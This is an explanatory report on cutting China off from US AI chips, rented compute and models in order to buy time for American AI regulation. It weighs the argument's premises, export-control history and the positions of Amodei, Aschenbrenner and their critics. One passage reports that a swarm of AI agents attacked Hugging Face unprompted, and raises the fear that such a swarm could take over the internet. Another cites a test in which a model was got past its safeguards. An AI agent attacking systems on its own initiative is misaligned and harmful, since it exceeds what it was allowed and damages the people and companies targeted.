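# Cutting China off from US AI technology to buy time for domestic regulation

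## What the proposal is and what it assumes the reader knows

Some people who want the United States to regulate or slow down artificial intelligence argue that the country should first cut China off from American AI technology. China would lose access to American chips, rented computing power, models and expertise. Chinese developers would fall further behind, and the United States could take its time over safety rules at home without a Chinese company overtaking it. Here, *cutoff* means any US measure of this kind, from a ban on chip sales to a block on Chinese users of an American model.

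The proposal uses familiar measures for an unusual purpose. Export controls are normally meant to slow Chinese AI and give the United States more time to advance its own, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). This proposal would use the extra time for domestic regulation instead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian recounts hearing from several people in Washington that stricter controls would put the country further ahead and so make it "more comfortable with pacing".

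Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible, without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend). Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined principles for American legislation and repeated that safety talks with China should accompany "holding the line on export controls".

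### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what it writes in response to an input. Training adjusts the weights in two stages.

In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across much of the text on the internet, and corrects its weights after each batch of predictions. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes post-training as the stage that turns the base model into a system that can write code, reason and use tools. The main method in post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets a goal, such as solving a hard maths problem, lets the model try different approaches, and strengthens whatever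 led to success.

Compute (computing power) has shifted quickly from pretraining to post-training. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that Qian cites, estimates that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024, and projects that it will take 55% by late 2026. It projects that pretraining's share will fall from 67% to 7% over the same period.

Qian points out that American and Chinese laboratories pretrain on largely the same internet, so pretraining gives neither side much of an edge. The skills that come from post-training are expensive to discover, but they are visible in a model's answers, and a rival can train its own model on those answers, a practice called distillation. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* likens the copying model to a student with a tutor, who learns faster than someone working alone. Distillation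 is why the proposal covers models as well as chips.

Both stages need many chips. Analysts usually count compute in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that performs at best roughly 10^15 operations a second. A very large training run of 10^26 operations would take a single H100 about three thousand years. Developers therefore link tens of thousands of chips into a cluster, with fast connections because the chips must constantly exchange results. Reinforcement learning also requires extra computation because the model must produce many full attempts at a problem before the developer knows which ones to reinforce.

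Besides training, a laboratory needs chips for the experiments that come before a big run and for serving customers afterwards. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) uses a comparison with factory equipment to argue that export controls have more effect on a whole ecosystem than on any one training run. A developer short of chips may still get enough to train one impressive model, but then struggle to run it for millions of people.

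### Who controls the chips

Nvidia, in California, designs the chips that most AI developers want. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures and packages most of them, as Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* explains. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron supply much of the equipment for coating and etching the wafers. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly enough to keep it working. South Korean companies dominate that market.

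According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on AI risk, the United States and the Netherlands began blocking sales of ASML's best machines to China in 2019, and the United States banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. Much of the chip supply chain lies outside the United States, so the US government cannot cut China off from it without allied governments' cooperation.

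China has its own, weaker version of each link. Huawei designs the processors and the state-backed foundry SMIC makes them, but Mint reports that SMIC has little capacity, expands slowly and cannot produce the most advanced generations of chip, largely because it has trouble getting the tools. The memory maker CXMT has started making a type of high-bandwidth memory that the Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year used Chinese-made memory. The rest used stockpiled memory, smuggled memory or slower substitutes.

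The resulting gap in output is large. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think-tank, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think-tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. That is about 1 to 2% of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States. The Institute for Progress campaigns for tighter controls, so it is useful to compare its estimate with another. The research group Epoch AI puts Huawei's output this year at under 4% of the computing power Nvidia ships worldwide, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report from ServerNews that draws on the South China Morning Post. The two figures measure slightly different things but agree on the order of magnitude.

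China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian argues that advanced chips and memory remain the binding constraint.

### What an export control is

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sets the rules for AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American designs, software or machinery, so BIS can stop a shipment from Taiwan.

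A licence requirement allows a sale to go ahead if officials approve it. The seller first checks whether the chip is powerful enough to be on the control list, and then where it is going and who the buyer is. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the restrictions also apply to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips end up. If the sale needs a licence, the seller applies to BIS, which can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. Later owners must do the same when they re-export the chip to another country, and often when they transfer it within one.

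Some requirements depend on what the seller knows. For example, under the newest rule, as described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter supplying a foreign data center must obtain and keep records of how that data center vets its customers. If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before going ahead.

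Officials have enough discretion to tighten or loosen a cutoff without changing the text of the regulation. The United States forbids the sale of Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell chips to China, Tom's Hardware reports, but considers H200 sales case by case and imposes a 25% tariff on them. ServerNews lists further conditions: the exporter must show that American buyers will not face a shortage, the Chinese customer must adopt compliance procedures, and the chips must be available for independent testing in the United States. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year under its latest rule, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that the agency will review them case by case with no stated factors.

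Export law developed around the transfer of goods, software and technical information, and renting out a chip transfers none of these. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised for years that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could therefore use them over the internet, which is called remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. BIS acted against remote access in November 2026.

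### The two industries in late 2026

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They mostly sell access to their best models without releasing the weights. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

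China's AI developers fall into two groups with different finances. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) are technology conglomerates that build AI alongside profitable older businesses. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax are start-ups. They lose money, and Mint reports that they have to keep releasing new models to raise the funds to stay in business. The conglomerates are thought to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they get first access to the best domestic ones. A chip shortage could therefore put a start-up like MiniMax out of business, while Tencent would only be inconvenienced.

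Even the conglomerates' AI businesses are small compared with the American ones. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice that many each week. Qian notes that DeepSeek had one-twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

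Most Chinese developers also release the weights of their best models, so anyone can download and adapt them. They usually keep the training data and code private, which is why people in the field say "open weights" rather than "open source". Releasing the weights makes the models cheap and popular. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 came out in June at less than a tenth of the price of Anthropic's latest model, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. In August, seven of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to hundreds of models, were Chinese and had open weights. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites this figure from a report by Mozilla, which advocates open models.

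Popularity has not brought in much money. Developers of closed models took 96% of the revenue on the same marketplace between May and September 2025 (an earlier period, so the two figures are not exactly comparable). Models that are free to download also still need chips to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more AI processors. But once the weights are released, nobody can recall them, and users in America can download them as easily as users in China.

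### Capability lead and compute lead

People who talk about America's AI lead over China often mean either the capability lead or the compute lead, and the difference matters a great deal for this proposal. The capability lead is how many months the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. The compute lead is America's advantage in computing power. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs and favours tighter controls, describes a large lead in compute and a small one in model intelligence.

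According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, Chinese models should be about 13 months behind. They are actually about seven months behind, though estimates vary.

A 16-fold compute advantage gives a lead of only 13 months, even on paper, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the ratio adds a little over three months. By the same arithmetic, a cutoff that halved China's compute would add about three months to the capability lead rather than doubling it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, adds that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses, so no single developer has the national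 total.

Fast following also contributed to the drop from 13 months to seven. The term covers all the ways a trailing developer gains from the leader's work, including distillation and knowing that something can be done. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

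Some analysts also express the compute lead in months, meaning the time China needs to reach a given American level of computing power. A month of compute lead is not equivalent to a month of capability lead. Before the November rule on remote access, the Institute for Progress expected China's total compute to nearly double in a year, from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews. At that rate, a twofold advantage in compute amounts to about twelve months of compute lead but only about three months of capability lead.

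## The argument, premise by premise, and who makes it

Supporters of a cutoff see the US lead in AI capability as time the country can use. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if America were two years ahead of China, it could spend six months of that lead making its own AI systems safe and still be ahead. Export controls were his best guess at how to get such a lead, though he warned that the attempt "may be futile".

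Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Fear of being overtaken by China is a main obstacle to AI regulation in the United States.
2. Chinese AI progress depends on American technology, so denying China that technology slows it.
3. The months that a cutoff adds to the American lead exceed the months that regulation uses up.
4. The US government would use the extra months for oversight.
5. The costs of the cutoff do not cancel the gain.

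The conclusion is that the United States should cut China off, and regulate AI at home while the longer lead lasts.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. They aren't independent, but the calculation shows how someone can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

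### What fails if a premise is false

Politicians talk as if fear of China stands in the way of regulation. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules, and cites advertisements for a ten-year ban on state AI laws that warned against letting China get the upper hand. In September 2026 President Trump wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the standard objection to American AI laws, that China would jump ahead, was "absolutely correct".

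But opponents of regulation have other reasons too. Trump also called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and said that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces much of the talk of an AI race to technology executives. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper ad the day after Trump's inauguration, telling him that America must win "the AI War". In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. If fear of China is mainly a talking point for people who would oppose regulation anyway, a longer lead won't change their minds.

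The cutoff gains time only if Chinese developers depend on American technology. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The word "controllable" excludes China's engineers and power stations, which also help it keep up but which Washington can't take away.

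The premise about months requires the cutoff to add at least as many months to America's lead as regulation takes away. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the lead is seven months, the cutoff adds six, and regulation slows American companies by nine. America would still be ahead, but by only four months, and politicians who were too worried to regulate with a seven-month lead would hardly be less worried with a shorter one. A government that could tolerate a smaller lead might not need a cutoff at all, because it could give up some of the seven months it already has.

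A cutoff might also be unnecessary if Chinese developers learn so much from American models that a slowdown in America would slow them too. The Substack essay *America First* raises this possibility for open models outside the United States, though its writer calls it speculation.

If the government wouldn't use the time to regulate, the cutoff fails as a way to get regulation, though it may still succeed by other standards. The argument can also fail because the cutoff does too much harm, even if everything else in it is right. Gaining a year would not be worth it if China responded by withholding materials that American industry needs, or if the cutoff ended any chance of a safety agreement between the two governments.

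### Other reasons for the same controls

Most people who want to keep American chips out of China have aims other than giving the US time to regulate AI. There are at least three such aims, and one person may hold several.

Some want to keep advanced AI away from the Chinese military. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how discussion in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to China and led to the first sweeping controls in October 2022. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) reports that China's People's Liberation Army has since used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

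Others want American companies to dominate the world market. At a Senate hearing in December 2025, Chris Coons, a Democrat, called the advantage in chips "our sole competitive critical advantage in AI", according to MeriTalk's *Senators Consider Tougher Chip Controls to Halt China’s AI Rise*. Still others see a race to more powerful AI and want America to move as fast as possible while slowing China down. Senator Jon Husted said America must "compete and win in the technology race" when he introduced four bills on export controls and Chinese technology in August 2026, according to Siasat's *US senators target China tech loopholes*.

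Unlike the proposal to buy time, these aims don't depend on domestic regulation. Suppose the United States cuts China off completely but passes no AI law, and Chinese models fall from seven months behind American ones to eighteen. The Chinese military would get each new capability almost a year later, so the cutoff would have achieved its military purpose. Foreign customers would have fewer good Chinese models to choose from, which would help American sales. The people who wanted to win at full speed would be happiest, because American companies would be further ahead and nothing would have slowed them down.

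A cutoff slows Chinese companies but doesn't by itself give America more time to regulate. American companies still reach each dangerous capability on the same date and with the same safeguards. They may even get there slightly sooner because, as 80,000 Hours points out, computing power is so scarce that other customers, mostly American, will buy any chip that doesn't go to China. A longer lead over China makes it politically easier for America to slow down, but only the regulation itself creates any extra time.

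Votes for export controls are therefore weak evidence of support for the whole argument. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wants Congress to act on AI risks and has proposed a bill to decouple American AI from China. But even he could want each for its own sake, without believing that decoupling buys time for regulation.

### How the argument developed

An early version of the argument appears in *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. The essay's argument is mostly military. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to be militarily decisive. He compared a lead of one to three years to the technological advantage that let the US-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in a hundred-hour ground war in 1991.

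He also argued that a lead would make AI development safer. A country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment to check that its systems were under control. A two-year lead would leave room for such a delay, but with only two months, he thought, America would almost certainly race ahead regardless, out of fear of what China might build. He dismissed the alternative, an international treaty, as fanciful, because either side could gain so much by breaking it.

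Aschenbrenner expected America's lead to come from better algorithms rather than from a chip shortage in China. He wrote that China could already make good enough chips and could build power stations faster than the United States, and he feared that it would steal the algorithms from poorly guarded laboratories. His essay supports using a lead to work on safety, but gives little support to the idea that denying China chips would create one. The shortage of Chinese chips and memory in 2026 suggests that he underestimated how much hardware would matter.

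Amodei focused on chips. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap and capable models alarmed investors, he defended export controls as a way of "keeping democratic nations at the forefront of AI development". His reasons then were mostly military. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes his warning that if China got millions of chips, it could put more talent and capital into military uses of AI and take a commanding lead.

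In the ChinaTalk interview, which followed within weeks, he connected the controls to regulation. He said that if the two countries were about even, both would rationally keep pushing forward because the economic and military rewards were so large. America could stay ahead by speeding up or by holding China back, but the faster American companies went, the less time they had to be careful. Export controls, he argued, avoided much of that trade-off by slowing China instead. He said he had long thought it important to keep America ahead but was talking about it publicly for the first time.

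He used the idea again that year in *The urgency of interpretability* (Amodei, 2025), an essay about methods for seeing what happens inside an AI model. He argued that the controls would provide a "security buffer" that gave this research time to mature.

The clearest short statement of the argument comes at the end of *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026). Amodei called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down. But he thought a "slight moderation" was possible. Denying authoritarian states chips and chipmaking equipment would set them back by a few years. The democracies could use that buffer to build AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to win comfortably. Laws and industry standards would restrain competition among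 their own companies. He conceded that American policymakers had largely rejected both the controls and the regulation.

Four months later, Anthropic's paper *2028* estimated that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they closed the loopholes in their chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. The paper also cautiously states the premise about fear, that governments in a neck-and-neck race "could become reluctant" to pass rules on AI because they worry about falling behind.

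Yet *2028* mostly argues for the other three aims. In the good one of its two imagined futures, America is one to two years ahead and the lead is still growing, so America is not using it to slow down. American AI supplies the world economy, the United States has a military and diplomatic advantage over Beijing, and democracies get "breathing room" to set rules for AI. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese data centers spread across poorer countries.

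Anthropic then recommends closing the gaps in chip controls, restricting Chinese access to American models, and promoting American AI abroad. None of these would regulate American developers, so a government could follow every recommendation in the paper and produce the test case described above, a cutoff with no domestic regulation.

In June, Amodei described export controls, transparency laws and the collection of data on jobs as measures that kept options open, but he wrote that they "are not enough".

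By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wanted much more than a slight moderation. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, unprompted. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

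Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each AI company, agreeing on limits to the pace of development within the democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his argument that the second step can slow the democories only as much as their lead allows, since Chinese projects could otherwise pull ahead. He therefore asked for an end to sales of advanced chips to China, and for action against smuggling and unauthorized distillation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him as wanting the lead to be "as large as possible".

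That phrase poses a small problem for the argument, because a lead is only useful as a buffer if the government is willing to let it shrink, and a government that wants the largest possible lead may never think it is time to do so.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published on 30 November, pairs the demand for a cutoff with an outline of domestic legislation. Of all his statements, it comes closest to the full argument, because it includes the rules that the cutoff is meant to allow time for. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end remote access from China to data centers. He would also protect model weights and confidential details of algorithms, and act more firmly against distillation. He thinks tighter controls would preserve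 the American lead and give companies room to develop their models more carefully. He still rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### Supporters outside the AI companies

Few independent writers endorse the whole argument. 80,000 Hours comes close in a podcast episode hosted by Luisa Rodriguez. She thinks developers should make current systems safe before they build more powerful ones, even if that means slowing down. She responds to the objection that China would then catch up by arguing that China keeps up only with American help, through chips it buys, rents or smuggles and models it copies. This directly supports the premise about dependence, but it doesn't show that Congress would use the extra time.

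80,000 Hours took that up after the November elections in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. The host, Rob Wiblin, expects majorities in both parties to support stronger export controls, but he values the controls mainly because they would give the US more leverage if it ever sought an AI treaty with China. That purpose requires the US to keep its lead as a bargaining advantage rather than use it up to make time for regulation.

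Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress support part of the argument. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they propose extending the US lead over China "to buy more time to manage risks" and to gain leverage in negotiations. They see the extra time as a precaution that the country may never need. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, and they worry that a government would regulate badly. They would have officials set thresholds in advance. If AI research became automated to a dangerous degree, officials would then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

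Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, supports the controls but thinks Amodei asks for too little. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he agrees that America should not sell China chips, chipmaking tools or data centers, and writes that "it really is this simple." But he objects to Amodei's hostile framing of China and to the idea that a slight moderation of AI development is the most anyone can hope for. He thinks the current path will probably kill everyone, and he wishes Amodei had discussed building the capacity for a real slowdown.

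ChinaTalk and the research group Forethought have published calculations relevant to how many months are at stake. Publishing such calculations can support the premise about months without endorsing the rest of the argument.

### Would a Chinese lead be dangerous?

Stefan Bauschard, who writes on AI and education, agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He quotes Amodei's claim that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that even if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard calls this chain of reasoning incomplete.

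He first asks what China would lead in. One country might have the best model on mathematical tests while the other has more AI in its factories and weapons. A lead matters when it lets one side do something the other can't stop, and a model that tops a ranking for a month may not do that. Besides AI, drones need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* also critiques the race argument. The first hidden premise it lists is that AI could give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an advantage large enough for complete world domination.

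Bauschard also sees a contradiction between Amodei's warnings about safety, in which AI may escape human control, and his arguments about China, in which the same AI is an obedient tool of the Chinese state.

These criticisms concern an assumption behind the five premises, that being overtaken by China would be bad enough to justify so much effort to prevent it. If it wouldn't be, America could regulate now, accept a smaller lead and skip the cutoff. So the criticisms don't support opposing regulation because of China.

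A supporter might reply that fear of falling behind China blocks regulation whether or not it is justified, so a longer lead would still help. That is true, but if the fear is exaggerated, saying so would be easier than cutting China off, and a campaign for a cutoff that dwells on the Chinese threat could make the fear worse.

Anthropic's paper gives the best reply, a concrete example. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help. The makers of the Firefox web browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have searched American infrastructure for the same kinds of weakness before anyone repaired them. This is a specific capability that works on real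 software, and a head start of a few months gives defenders time to use it first. Anthropic is describing its own model, but the example meets most of Bauschard's demands. It doesn't establish that China could dominate democracies militarily, so his point about factories and supply lines still stands.

The charge of contradiction is weaker, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities. Either a Chinese developer loses control of its AI, which is dangerous for everyone, or it keeps control and the Chinese government gains a powerful tool. There is some evidence for the first worry. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards,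 compared with 8% for American models. However, the test measures resistance to misuse, which is only loosely related to whether a developer can control its own AI. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company.

### Who would profit

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that China is "just nanoseconds behind" and has argued for selling it more chips so that Chinese developers keep using American technology. 80,000 Hours notes that this solution fits his business neatly. But American customers are short of computing power, so Nvidia could sell many of the same chips elsewhere, and its larger interest is probably in keeping Huawei from taking the Chinese market.

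David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that America was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", but he still pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. The New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he shaped policy. Sacks says that ethics officials approved the arrangement. His push for looser restrictions is weak evidence against the premise about fear, since someone who mainly feared losing the lead would probably want tighter controls.

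American AI companies benefit from a cutoff. NDTV reports that cheap Chinese models threaten to take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Chips that can't be sold to China also remain available for American companies to buy. Anthropic has particular reasons to care how investors and officials see it. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and The Decoder mentions its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The Decoder also reports the complaint that the company stokes fear to limit competition.

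These interests favour a cutoff much more clearly than they favour regulation. A company that only wanted weaker rivals would campaign for export controls but not for rules on itself. Anthropic's record on such rules is mixed. It supported recent transparency laws in California and New York, but Mowshowitz says it used the case for limited intervention against SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill. More recently, it has held itself back by postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That delay is small compared with the year or two that Amodei has said would make a real difference.

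## Cutting off chips and rented computing power

The argument for a cutoff assumes that Chinese AI developers depend on American technology. Analysts can roughly estimate that dependence for computing power, because a Chinese developer has only four ways to get it: buy American chips under licence, rent them in a data center abroad, buy smuggled ones, or use chips made in China. Washington has some control over the first three but not over Chinese-made chips, though these rely partly on foreign tools and memory.

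### Where China's compute comes from

Chinese companies still use chips they bought legally in earlier years, but they probably get few new ones through licensed purchases at the moment. The United States forbids sales of the best current chips, and Mint reports that Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200, an older Nvidia chip that Washington allows.

Renting and smuggling bring in much more. The Institute for Progress, whose figures Mint cites, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips a further fifth. That leaves a little over half for Chinese-made chips and legal imports together. Mint doesn't explain how the Institute worked out these shares. The smuggling figure is probably the less reliable of the two, because customs records don't cover smuggled chips and estimates have to rely on indirect evidence.

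In November 2026, ChinaTalk published its own model, in which remote access makes up about a fifth of the total. For the overseas part, it used Epoch AI's data on large data centers to count the capacity at sites whose tenants are probably Chinese. Nearly all of that capacity is in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Capacity at the Johor sites and at one on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam grew by about 0.7 million H100-equivalents between January and October.

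In April, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rented more than a third of their compute. Visible rented capacity has risen since then, so the drop to a fifth probably comes mostly from the change in method. ChinaTalk calls the new numbers illustrative.

Still, the two groups' estimates are closer than their percentages suggest. The Institute for Progress puts China's total this year at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, with nearly a quarter of that, about 1.1 million, rented. ChinaTalk puts rented clusters at roughly 1.2 million. The two seem to agree on how much China rents but not on its total.

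Remote access rose to a third of the total when ChinaTalk counted only compute that could train frontier models. Training these models requires large clusters, and rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six of their leading models. Chinese companies can't buy Blackwell chips legally, so the laboratories must have rented or smuggled any they used.

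Rented compute is also the only kind that the United States can take away. No regulation will remove chips already in a Shenzhen data center, and a ban on sales only slows the growth of China's supply. But a data center operator in Johor can end a Chinese customer's contract, which immediately reduces the compute that customer has.

### Four years of rules

The first broad controls came in October 2022. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), they covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the processing power of the H100 but a slower connection, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. DeepSeek later reported training its V3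 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the new test used performance density, which is processing power relative to the size of the chip. A density limit stops a manufacturer from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each pass. BIS also extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' foreign affiliates and to 43 countries, to catch chips routed to China through third countries.

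This left two openings. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with far less processing power but fast memory, which made it better for running models than for training them. Chinese companies could also still rent computing power, which BIS had advised in 2009 was outside its rules, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

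In its last days, the Biden administration tried to limit renting indirectly. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI diffusion rule, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could import chips fairly freely, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo could not. Every other country got a quota of roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, and could double it through an agreement with Washington. A country with a quota that small could not have hosted hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese tenants.

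Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would repeal it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* says that BIS instead told suppliers to treat training models for Chinese companies on rented chips as a red flag, a sign that the work might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A red flag obliges a seller to ask questions but does not forbid the deal, and renting kept growing. The repeal also left companies unsure which older rules survived. In May 2026 BIS had to confirm that Chinese-owned companies outside China still needed licences to buy advanced chips, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports.

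Policy on direct sales swung even more. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a licence for it, and in July it relented. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS would now decide licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. One condition is that total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. Another is that the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, so that companies on American blacklists can't use the chips remotely.

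Within eight months, the US government banned a weak chip, allowed it again and then approved a much stronger one. Any plan to use a lead over several years has to allow for the possibility that chip policy will change within a year.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS announced the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 15 November and filed it for public inspection the next day. It took effect on 19 November. According to ChinaTalk, BIS acted under pressure from an unresolved scandal over chip diversion and alleged espionage at Nvidia, during which the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly stepped down. Under an executive order, the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

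Anyone who ships advanced chips to a foreign data center now needs a licence if they know that the data center gives, or will give, Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

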